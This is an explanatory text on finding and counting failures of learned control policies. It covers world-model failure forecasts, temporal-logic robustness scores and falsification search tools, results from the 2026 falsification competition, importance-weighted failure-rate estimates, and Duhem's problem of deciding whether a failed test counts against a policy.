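DreamTest, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, uses a world model to decide which conditions to run in a simulator. It works for policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose training has already produced thousands of trials. Earlier failure predictors, including one that learned from the failures of weaker agents, used only the starting conditions and the outcome of each trial. DreamTest also learns from every step in between. For each candidate condition $c$, it generates $K$ predicted trials and computes a failure score:

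$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} w_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}.$$

Here $w_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that trial $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that the trial is a failure if it ends there. Running the high-scoring conditions in the simulator then shows whether the policy really fails.

Xu and colleagues corrected two sources of error in earlier comparisons. First, the policy keeps changing during training, so a condition that made it fail early may not make the final policy fail. When they reran logged conditions with the final policy, 2% of the outcomes changed for a parking car, 8% for a walking humanoid and 10% for a small self-driving car. Second, some searches start from recorded failures and may find them again. In one search on the self-driving car, about 33 of 37 failures were exact repeats. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only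 failures of the final policy in conditions that the log did not already list as failures.

Each method could propose 50 conditions, and the table shows the average number of new failures over ten runs.

| System | Best DreamTest search | Best search with another surrogate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Self-driving car | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

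The gain for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on either car and at most four on the humanoid, so even the weaker of these surrogates were much better than no forecast.

Predicting the whole trial helped most where the outcome depended on a long interaction. For the self-driving car, Xu and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failures ahead of successes, on a scale where a random ranking would get about 0.12. DreamTest's scores reached 0.39, but only 0.18 when they were based on the starting conditions alone. For the humanoid, predicting the trial made little difference, probably because its starting pose largely determines whether it falls. The predicted trials drifted away from the real ones in all three systems, but DreamTest only needs them to rank failures ahead of successes, because the simulator checks each proposed failure.

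### Why a forecast can't replace the test

A world model can rank policies correctly even if all its scores are wrong. Write $J(\pi)$ for the real average score of policy $\pi$, $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for the model's estimate, and $b(\pi) = J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)$ for the model's error. For two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$,

$$\big[J(\pi) - J(\mu)\big] - \big[\hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\mu)\big] = b(\pi) - b(\mu).$$

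If a world model underrates two policies by the same amount, the errors cancel and the comparison is exact. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested how much this helps with 45 policies for each of two simulated walking and running bodies. The model ranked about 98% of all policy pairs correctly for one body and 90% for the other.

They then trained ten policies per body a little further, using only the world model to judge improvement. Real scores fell on average for both bodies, and the model's estimates fell by much less. One policy's real score fell by more than half, from 328.8 to 150.0, while the model's estimate rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9.

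With two or four real trials per comparison, Ariq and Ahmad detected none of the declines. With eight, they detected two thirds for one body and still none for the other, partly because their statistical method required very strong evidence. The engineer can't use the same world model to improve the cup arm and then to confirm the improvement, because the errors no longer cancel once training has moved the policy into situations that the model predicts badly.

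Better world models will make such errors rarer, but accuracy can only guarantee so much. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for any broad enough set of policies, a world model that isn't equivalent to the real system will rate some policy above one that is actually better. Trivial cases aside, this holds even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies.

Selection makes the problem worse, because it favours the model's largest errors. Suppose the arm succeeds 90% of the time at each of 1,000 placements, and the forecasts scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest forecast will typically be about 58%, even though that placement is no worse than the others. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that this kind of exaggeration can grow with the number of candidates even when the errors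 average zero. They also describe a materials science laboratory that, guided by a model's rankings, reported dozens of new compounds. Independent researchers concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to use predictions freely to suggest tests, but to base every certified conclusion on real evaluations. A bad forecast can then waste trials without corrupting a conclusion. If a forecast wrongly predicts failure, the engineer wastes a few trials at a placement where the arm works. A forecast that wrongly predicts success is more dangerous, because she may never test that placement.

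Predictions can still reduce the number of real trials if she measures their error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* runs a random sample of the simulated trials on the real robot as well and estimates the success rate as

$$\text{average simulated result} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the matched trials}.$$

Suppose the simulated arm succeeds at 900 of 1,000 placements, or 90%. The engineer repeats 40 of these on the real table and counts 32 successes, compared with 36 in simulation. The simulator's success rate on those 40 was ten percentage points too high, so she subtracts ten points from the 90% and reports 80%. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%, although it saves none if the simulator is poor enough.

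The corrected figure is still an average, so it can't support a claim about every placement. To test that claim, the engineer should run most of her real trials at the placements where the policy is forecast to do worst. She should also run some at randomly chosen placements where it is forecast to do well, because otherwise she can't find the faults that the forecasts miss.

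## Searching for failures automatically

Forecasts suggest where to test before the engineer runs any trials. If she has a simulator of the arm and its table, she can also let a program choose the trials, using each result to pick the next. This failure search works better when each trial returns a score for how close the run came to failing, because the program can use near misses to find a failure. If trials return only a pass or a fail and the policy passes nearly every time, the results give the program almost no information about what to try next.

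### Scoring how close a run came to failing

To get a graded score, the engineer writes her requirement in a formal language. A widely used one is signal temporal logic, which, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, extends an older logic to measured quantities that change continuously over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as "speed ≤ 120". The engineer joins these with "and", "or" and "not", and adds time with "always" and "eventually", each over a stated interval. The requirement that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds becomes

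$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(\text{speed} \le 120),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$, for "globally", means "always".

A program can check this formula against a recorded run and return true or false. It can also return a number, the robustness value $\rho$, which is the margin by which the run met the requirement or broke it. For the speed limit, the worst moment in the window decides the margin:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \big[120 - \text{speed}(t)\big] = 120 - \text{top speed in the window}.$$

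A run that peaks at 95 scores 25, and one that peaks at 118 scores 2. A run that peaks at 121 scores −1, and a negative score means the run failed.

Longer requirements get their scores from their parts:

| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Quantity ≤ limit | The limit minus the quantity |
| Not A | Minus the value of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
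| Always A, over an interval | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| Eventually A, over an interval | The largest value of A in the interval |

"A and B" takes the smaller value because it fails as soon as either part does.

The engineer can score the cup arm in the same way. Suppose the tray is round, and the cup stands safely if its centre is within 10 cm of the tray's centre. With $d$ for that distance in centimetres and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", the requirement that the cup reach the tray within 60 seconds and stay there for five more is

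$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,(d \le 10).$$

If the arm sets the cup down 4 cm from the tray's centre and leaves it there, the run scores 6. At 9 cm it scores 1, and at 12 cm it scores −2. Ordinary evaluation would count the first two runs as identical successes. A search program would next try conditions similar to those of the second run, because it came close to failing.

### The search loop

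Finding a failure now means finding a test condition with a score below zero, so the engineer can use any method that minimises a function. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a loop on which several of today's tools still build:

1. The search program proposes a starting state and a set of inputs.
2. A simulator runs the system with them.
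3. A monitor computes the robustness value of the run.
4. If the value is negative, the program reports a failure. Otherwise it uses the value to choose the next proposal.

An input that changes over time, such as the position of a car's throttle, has to be reduced to a few numbers before the search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues set the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the simulator filled in the values between them. Their search for a speeding car therefore runs over ten numbers. For the cup arm, five numbers would describe the positions of the cup and tray and the brightness of the lamp.

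When Abbas and colleagues' program finds no failure, it returns the run with the lowest score, so the engineer learns where the safety margin is thinnest. They point out that this is useful even for a system already proved correct.

The loop needs a simulator that lets the program set the test condition. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) note in *Gimitest* that most simulators for reinforcement learning do not let testers set the starting conditions. Their open-source tool wraps around such a simulator and sets those conditions at the start of each run.

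Search programs differ mainly in how they choose the next proposal. The score usually has many low points that are not the lowest, and a program that only ever moves downhill will get stuck in one of them. Corso and colleagues survey the ways around this. In simulated annealing, the program makes a random change to its current condition and always accepts the change if the score falls. If the score rises from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the program still accepts it with probability

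$$e^{-\beta(\rho' - \rho)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, it would accept a move from a score of 2 to a score of 5 about 22% of the time, and such uphill moves let it escape a local minimum. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of conditions, combines parts of those with the lowest scores, and alters some of the results at random.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. Like Liao and colleagues' method, it uses a surrogate to choose each trial, but it looks for low scores instead of building an accurate map. The surrogate gives every untried condition a predicted score $\hat\mu$ and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma$. One common rule is to run the condition with the lowest $\hat\mu - \alpha\hat\sigma$. Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 8 with an uncertainty of 1 for a tray in the left corner, and 12 with an uncertainty of 5 for a tray at the far edge. With $\alpha = 2$, the corner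 gets a value of 6 and the far edge gets 2. The program therefore tries the far edge, even though its predicted score is higher, because that prediction is much less certain.

Other methods build the input one moment at a time. Plaku and colleagues did this with motion planning. Testers can also use reinforcement learning, training one policy to make another fail.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to propose inputs. When they listed the ten numbers for the car without explaining what they stood for, a small model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and it failed in one of ten runs. When they named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement, the same model succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average, since anyone who knows what a throttle does will try full throttle and no brake. Such knowledge helps less when the weak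 point lies inside a neural network. For a neural controller that holds a magnet in the air, a larger model found an input that violated the controller's requirement in only one of ten runs of up to 100 simulations, while random sampling found one in every run, after 38.6 simulations on average.

### Where a graded search stalls

This kind of search fails when the score doesn't change as the input changes. A car's gear is always a whole number, so requirements about gear changes produce only a few different scores. An input that nearly causes a bad shift can get the same score as one that is nowhere near causing one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' method failed in every run on two of the four gear requirements they tried.

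The same thing happens to testers who use a policy's training reward as the score. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Every success earns 500 points, so the reward doesn't distinguish a steady run from one in which the pole nearly fell. MDPFuzz, a program that uses rewards to guide its choice of tests, needed 2,341 tests on average to find the first failure, while random testing needed 492.

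In another of their tasks, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and it loses a point for every step it takes. A low score on a successful run therefore shows that the car came close to failing. MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests to find the first failure, compared with 2,177 for random testing. But that count excludes the 2,000 preparatory runs that MDPFuzz requires, so a tester starting from nothing would save very few runs.

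Lin and colleagues' own method doesn't use a score. The tester specifies which starting conditions make the task hardest, such as the largest permitted tilt and speed for the pole. The method tries those first, then spreads its tests evenly over the rest of the range. It found the first failure after 63 tests for the pole and 444 for the car. Starting with the hardest conditions is close to Popper's advice to look for faults where they might be expected. On these tasks, a rough idea of what is difficult was more useful than most of the guided searches.

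Scores can also mislead when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. For example, a requirement might say that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first eight seconds. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of the two values. If the engine peaks at 4,000 revolutions per minute, "not A" has a value of 1,000. B has a value of 30 if the car's speed peaks at 20, and 1 if it peaks at 49. The overall score is 1,000 in both runs, so it doesn't reflect how much closer the program came to breaking the speed limit in the second.

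The engineer could divide each quantity by its range before comparing them, but Corso and colleagues note that she may not know the range. They also describe a method that scores each quantity separately and learns during the search which score to follow.

### The 2026 falsification competition

A yearly competition compares these programs on the same systems. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Eight programs took part, each with ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers also report results for random sampling.

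The competition has two versions. In one, each team chooses the shape of its inputs, such as smooth curves. In the other, every input changes in steps at fixed moments. The table covers the second version, for which seven of the tools have results. It gives the number of runs out of ten that found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. All three requirements concern the same simulated car.

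| Search | How it chooses inputs | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | After shifting into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | If the engine stays below 3,000, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | At random | 0 | 10 (1.5) | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximate model, then checks the real one | 0 | 10 (1.7) | 4 (982) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on robustness and a hand-written score | 0 | 10 (13) | 9 (294) |
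| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (13) | 10 (53) |
| FlexiFal | Fits a decision tree to earlier scores | No result | 10 (75) | 10 (265) |
| ForeSee | Chooses which parts of the requirement to score | 8 (473) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (252) |
| GLLMPro | Asks a language model | 10 (1) | 10 (1.7) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (4.1) | 6 (782) |

The tools differ most on the speed limit. Random sampling never broke it in 15,000 simulations over ten runs. The car exceeds 120 only with nearly full throttle and hardly any braking for most of the 20 seconds, and a random input seldom combines these. Part-X, another search method from the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, broke the limit in all ten runs and estimated that at most about 0.06% of inputs do so. GLLMPro broke it with its first proposal every time. ATheNA never broke it, although its team had written a score by hand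 that favours high throttle and low braking.

Random sampling broke the third-gear requirement in one or two attempts, so an engineer who compared search programs on this requirement alone would conclude that she didn't need a search program.

The results for the third requirement are more surprising, because random sampling found a violation in every run, while ARIsTEO found one in only four. This requirement combines engine speed with road speed, so misleading scores are a plausible cause. ForeSee, which is designed to handle differences of scale, succeeded every time with about half as many simulations as random sampling. CRLFal was faster still. It rewards its search after each part of a simulation, according to how much that part contributed to a violation, so it doesn't depend on one score for the whole simulation.

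The tools were tested under different conditions, and Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. GLLMPro receives the names of the signals, and ATheNA's team studied each system to write the tool's extra scores. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations per run. Ψ-TaLiRo, whose results date from 2025, spread a single budget of 1,500 simulations over all the car's requirements, so its five and six successes probably understate what it could do with a full budget for each requirement.

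The permitted inputs also affect how hard a requirement is to break. One requirement is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling broke it in all ten runs with stepped inputs but in only one of ten in the other version, presumably because abrupt throttle changes cause quick gear changes. So when the engineer reports how hard it was to make her arm fail, she has to say which conditions the program could choose from.

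In the 2026 competition, every tool that tried to find a violation of one requirement failed, in both versions. The requirement is that a neural-network controller keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, found a violation in all ten of its runs in the 2025 competition, after 45 simulations on average.

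### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search that only minimises the robustness value may return a failure that nobody needs to worry about. If the program may shake the table during a trial, it will soon discover that the arm drops the cup in an earthquake. The engineer would rather know the most ordinary disturbance that makes the arm fail. Corso and colleagues write this as

$$\arg\max_{x}\; p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi,$$

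where $p(x)$ is the probability of the series of disturbances $x$, and $f(x) \notin \psi$ means, as before, that the resulting run breaks the requirement.

Adaptive stress testing solves this problem by reinforcement learning. The program chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at each step of the trial, after which the state of the simulation is $s_t$, and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when the system fails} \\ -\lambda & \text{when the trial ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

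where $\lambda$ is a large number. The penalty makes any failure better than none. Among failures, the program earns most from the likeliest, because adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities is the same as taking the logarithm of their product.

Suppose a trial lasts ten seconds, and in each second the table stays still with probability 0.9, gets a light bump with probability 0.09, or gets a hard knock with probability 0.01. The arm drops the cup after one hard knock or three light bumps. A particular sequence with one knock and nine still seconds has probability $0.01 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.0039. One with three bumps and seven still seconds has probability $0.09^3 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.00035. Adaptive stress testing would report the sequence with the knock, which is about eleven times as likely.

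The method's best-known use is in aviation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues used it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths that end in a collision. The paper itself applies the method to maritime systems.

The result depends on the probabilities that the engineer supplies, and she may have to guess how often people bump a café table. The most likely single failure is also not always of the most common kind. One knock can fall in any of ten seconds, whereas three bumps can fall in 120 combinations of seconds. If the arm fails in all of these cases, trials with one knock and no bumps make up about 3.9% of the total, and trials with three bumps and no knock about 4.2%. An engineer who fixed only the one-knock failure that the search reported would leave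 more than half of these failures in place. She has to estimate the arm's overall failure rate separately.

### When a trial only passes or fails

The failure rate is hardest to estimate when the policy rarely fails and each trial returns only pass or fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied this case by training simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using reinforcement learning. Each trial began in a random standing pose, and a fall counted as a catastrophic failure. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 trials, so a tester who ran 10,000 random trials would have a 91% chance of seeing no fall. Even with 300,000 trials, more than were used for training, that chance would be about 6.5%.

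The goal was a predictor $f(x)$ of the probability that the policy fails from starting condition $x$. The usual way to train one is to fit a neural network to many successes and failures of the policy. But collecting a hundred failures of this humanoid would take about eleven million trials.

Uesato and colleagues used the failures of weaker versions instead. The humanoid fell often early in training, and the training program had already recorded the starting pose and outcome of each attempt. They trained the predictor on these records, giving it the starting pose and a description $\theta$ of the version that made the attempt, such as how far its training had progressed. To test the finished humanoid, they set $\theta$ to describe the final version and used the predictor to find the starting poses with the highest predicted risk of a fall.

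The program draws a random batch of starting poses from the ordinary mix, runs the humanoid from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with a fresh batch until the humanoid falls. Fresh batches protect the search when the predictor is badly wrong about one pose. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest method would be to find the single most dangerous pose and run the humanoid from it repeatedly.

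The table gives the median number of trials to the first failure, over five policies for each task. The second task is driving a simulated car without hitting a wall.

| Task | Random trials | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

On the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the guided search took six, whereas random testing would have taken 77 hours on average.

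Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. On the humanoid, this typically took about 10,000 trials to find a failure. One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of the poses that had made it fall in training, so replaying them found no failures, although it still fell from other poses. The predictor can find these other poses because it has learned what dangerous poses have in common.

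The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to those of the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case in which the risk splits into two factors,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ says how hard the starting condition is and $h$ how failure-prone the version is. If an early version fails a thousand times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn $g$ from a thousandth as many trials. It may estimate $h$ badly for the final version, but an error in $h$ multiplies every prediction by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the conditions unchanged.

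They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final policy fails in entirely new ways. This could easily happen with the cup arm. Early versions might drop cups because they grip badly, while the finished arm grips well but carries every cup to the tray's old spot even after the tray has moved. A predictor trained on the early versions would then lead the engineer to test slippery cups. The search also cannot find this fault if the tray never moves in any of the situations from which it draws candidates.

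### From chosen failures to an ordinary failure rate

A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 normal trials may fall within 33 when a tester searches for the worst starting poses, so nobody should read that result as a failure rate. But the tester can correct for this selection if she knows how much more often she tried each condition than it normally occurs.

The correction is called importance weighting. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The tester draws $n$ conditions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$, records $C_i = 1$ for a failure and $C_i = 0$ for a success, and estimates the ordinary failure rate as

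$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i.$$

A failure in a condition that she tested fifty times too often counts for a fiftieth. The estimate is right on average, because the tester meets condition $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and then multiplies by $p(x)/q(x)$, so that $q(x)$ cancels:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f_*(x).$$

Here $f_*(x)$ is the true probability of failure in condition $x$, and the right-hand side is the ordinary failure rate. The equation holds only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever the policy can fail in ordinary use.

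Suppose the tray stands in the left corner in 1% of ordinary trials. The arm fails there half the time, and elsewhere it fails in 0.2% of trials. The engineer runs 1,000 trials and puts the tray in the corner for half of them:

| Tray position | Trials | Failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corner | 500 | 250 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 5.00 |
| Elsewhere | 500 | 1 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 | 1.98 |

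She saw 251 failures, or 25.1%. The weighted total is 6.98, which makes the ordinary failure rate about 0.7%.

The optimal share of trials with the tray in the corner is less than half. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when the tester chooses each condition with probability proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. Under that rule, the tray would be in the corner in about 14% of trials in this example, and the engineer would need only about 37% as many trials as with ordinary sampling to get the same precision.

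The true risk $f_*$ is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor $f$ in its place. Their program draws a condition from the ordinary mix and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. A condition with a predicted risk of 64% has an 80% chance of a trial, and one with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance. The program can compute the weights from the predictor and a large sample of ordinary conditions, without a formula for $p(x)$. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided no predicted risk is zero.

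For the humanoid, 15,000 trials were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed 510,000. The driving task took 750 trials, compared with 11,000 for ordinary sampling. Uesato and colleagues could check this because they had measured the true rates separately, with 20 million trials for the humanoid and 5 million for the car.

They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 ordinary trials, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so a tester would have had to pick among them at random. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as a random pick.

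So the manufacturer's objection has an answer in principle, but the answer can fail, for example when the test rarely includes some of the conditions in which the policy fails. Suppose the engineer is so sure about the corner that she puts the tray anywhere else in only one trial in a thousand. Each failure elsewhere then has a weight of 990. In 1,000 trials she will almost certainly see no failures elsewhere, and she will report a rate of about 0.5% instead of 0.7%. In about one such test in 500, she will see one and report a rate of more than 99%. The estimate is still right on average over many tests, but she can't rely on that if she runs only one.

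Uesato and colleagues expect this danger to be limited in their case, since a predictor trained on weaker versions tends to overstate the risk. As a safeguard, they suggest running ordinary trials alongside the weighted ones and using the ordinary estimate if those trials produce several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of trials. Corso and colleagues advise testers to inspect the weights, because a few very large ones suggest that the weighted estimate is unreliable.

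The weights also require a known probability for each test condition. The graded searches choose each trial based on earlier scores, so the probability that they would reach a given condition is usually unknown. The failures they find show that the policy can fail, but an engineer who wants a failure rate has to draw a separate sample.

The most serious difficulty is that the tester may not know $p(x)$. Somebody programmed the simulator's mix of starting poses, but nobody has recorded how often café staff leave a tray in the left corner. If they do so in 10% of cases instead of 1%, the arm in the example fails 5.2% of the time instead of 0.7%. Weighting can't correct this error because the weights are calculated from the assumed mix. The engineer can report separate failure rates for the corner and the rest of the table, and each café owner can combine them according to how often trays are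 left in the corner at her café. This works as long as her tables differ from the engineer's only in how often the tray is in each place.

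## Deciding whether a failure counts against the policy

Suppose the engineer moves the tray by 20 centimetres and the cup lands on the bare table. She had predicted that the cup would land on the tray based on her claim about the arm, but she had also assumed that the camera was working, that the cup started in the right place, and that the arm could reach the new spot. If one of those assumptions was false, the arm may still be as good as she claimed.

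### Why a failed prediction doesn't show what is wrong

Philosophers name this problem after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also depends on other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. Write $H$ for the claim under test, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for these auxiliary assumptions, and $O$ for the predicted result. If

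$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow O$$

and $O$ does not occur, then at least one of $H, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false. Logic doesn't tell us which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the term "holist underdetermination" for this predicament.

One of Duhem's examples concerns polarised light. Franz Neumann had proposed that its vibrations are parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener worked out that two crossing beams should then produce alternating dark and bright bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that brightness depends on average potential energy instead.

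Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An engineer can't usefully take her policy apart, but she can examine most of her other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator behaves like the real table | The simulated cup slides too easily | Repeat the failure on the real arm |
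| The sensors work | Someone has knocked the camera | Compare today's picture of the empty table with one from training |
| Each trial starts as specified | The last trial left the cup out of place | Measure the starting positions, and run some trials on the old layout in between |
| The success rule gives the right verdict | A scoring program mistakes a standing cup for a fallen one | Give the program runs whose outcome is known |
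| The task is possible | The arm can't reach the new spot | Steer the arm there with a joystick |

The trials on the old layout can expose faults the engineer has not thought of. The arm normally succeeds there 95% of the time, so if it starts missing there too, the tray's new position can't be the whole explanation.

Programs that score trials also need testing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tested its checks by inserting seven kinds of defect, one at a time, into the scoring code of a benchmark for software agents. One of these defects had actually occurred in an earlier version of the scoring function, which altered the state of the environment and did not restore it.

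Engineers can also check a result by scoring the same runs with a second rule. *MANGO* (2026) generated rules that follow a robot's task step by step and compared them with benchmark rules that look only at the final state. The two agreed on 91% of 2,814 runs. Inspecting the disagreements by hand revealed mistakes in the generated rules, limits of the simulator, and faulty procedures that the final state did not show. Engineers can therefore use disagreements to choose which runs to inspect, but they still have to find out which rule is wrong.

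### Reported failures that a second program did not confirm

The falsification competition has cross-checked reported failures since 2021. Each team submits the inputs that it says broke a requirement, and Khandait and colleagues run them through an independent validator. The validator checks that the inputs were permitted, that they break the requirement, and that the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. In 2026, it did not confirm several of the reported failures.

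In one case, involving an engine's fuel controller, the rules required the throttle angle to stay below 61.2 degrees. The validator rejected some inputs from the tool ARIsTEO because they contained exactly 61.2. The original inputs had all been below the limit, but some were so close to it that exporting them to a file rounded them up. Khandait and colleagues concluded that the team and the validator were both correct, and that the file format's limited precision had caused the mismatch.

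The tool FalCAuN examines a run only at fixed sample points, so it can miss what happens between them. Suppose a requirement is that the gap between two cars reach 15 metres at some time within ten seconds. A tool that samples every five seconds might record gaps of 12, 14 and 13 metres and report a violation, although the gap was 16 metres after seven seconds. FalCAuN can now use the highest and lowest values between sample points, but this prevents the error only if the requirement does not nest one time condition inside another.

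Other mismatches remain unexplained. The search method Part-X reported violations in all ten runs for each of two fuel-control requirements, but the validator confirmed none of them. The organisers plan to investigate the discrepancies and check the validator for bugs.

### Which excuses are acceptable?

The engineer could abuse Duhem's point by blaming the camera whenever the arm misses. As Buchholz and Raidl recount, the philosopher Imre Lakatos saw that scientists can protect almost any theory this way. He accepted a change to an auxiliary assumption only if it led to new empirical content and did not merely reinterpret the awkward result. Popper similarly required that such a change not make the theory harder to test.

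"Someone knocked the camera" passes this test because the evaluator can check it. If it is true, today's pictures are displaced and the arm will find the tray once she straightens the camera. If the arm still misses, she has to give up the excuse. "Something must have been wrong with the equipment" fails because it implies nothing she could check.

Scientists sometimes reject an apparent refutation without finding the fault in the experiment. In *Finding the flaw in falsifiability*, Crease describes how, in 1925, the physicist Dayton Miller reported a slight difference in the speed of light where relativity allows none. Miller claimed this refuted Einstein's theory, but his colleagues did not accept the claim because hundreds of other experiments had found no difference. Two journalists later argued that the physicists should at least have treated relativity as provisional. Crease replies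 that suspending the theory over one contrary experiment would have been irrational.

Crease has a good case, but it depends on those other experiments, which had tested the same prediction. The engineer's 95 successes don't protect her claim in the same way, because the tray was in its old spot every time. If the arm misses a moved tray, she has no earlier successes with a moved tray to weigh against the miss, so she should repeat the trial.

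### Repeating a failure

Popper would also have asked for more trials, because he required a refuting effect to be reproducible. In his account, someone first has to propose a modest hypothesis that describes the effect and contradicts the theory, and this hypothesis then has to survive testing. For the cup arm, the hypothesis might be "with the tray in the left corner, this arm misses at least a fifth of the time", which anyone with access to the arm can test.

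If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, the engineer can repeat a failure either by replaying the same run exactly or by running new trials in the same condition.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes exact replay possible in a simulator. The tester fixes the starting state and the key from which the simulator generates its random numbers, and has the policy always take its most likely action. Every replay then produces the same run, so she can check the record and look for the moment when things went wrong. Repeated replays of a failure still count as one failure, and they don't measure how often it happens.

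Taking only the most likely action also changes the policy. Suppose a robot arm has to reach around a glass. It goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and it knocks the glass over whenever it goes right, so in use it fails 30% of the time. If it always took the most likely action, it would go left every time and never fail.

To test a claim about reliability, the engineer should therefore hold the condition fixed and let the random numbers vary. She can then apply the rejection rule she chose beforehand. She should not dismiss a failure just because it doesn't recur right away. If the arm fails 10% of the time in some condition, there is about a 35% chance that ten further trials will all succeed, and about a 4% chance that 30 will.

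In a software agent built on a language model, a failure can come from the model or from the harness, the software that processes the model's output and runs tools on its behalf. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) points out that repeating the user's request may not reproduce the failure, because the model may respond differently. The paper recommends saving or imitating the response that triggered the failure, so that developers can check whether they have fixed the harness. However, a saved response doesn't show how often the model would produce it, which matters for a claim about the whole agent.

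### Tasks that no policy could complete

A failure may be perfectly repeatable because the task is impossible. Suppose a delivery robot has to drive from a depot to a shop on a battery that lasts for 8 km. It can take a north road or a south road, each 5 km long, but roadworks sometimes block a road 2 km from the depot. The robot always tries the north road first. If it meets a barrier, it turns back and takes the south road. The trip would then be 9 km, so the robot runs out of power on the way.

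| Blocked road | What the robot can know at the depot | Robot | Planner with a complete map | Does the failure count against the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both roads are open | Arrives | Arrives | There is no failure |
| North | A sign says that the north road is closed | Runs out of power | Arrives by the south road | Yes |
| North | Nothing, since there is no sign | Runs out of power | Arrives by the south road | Not clearly |
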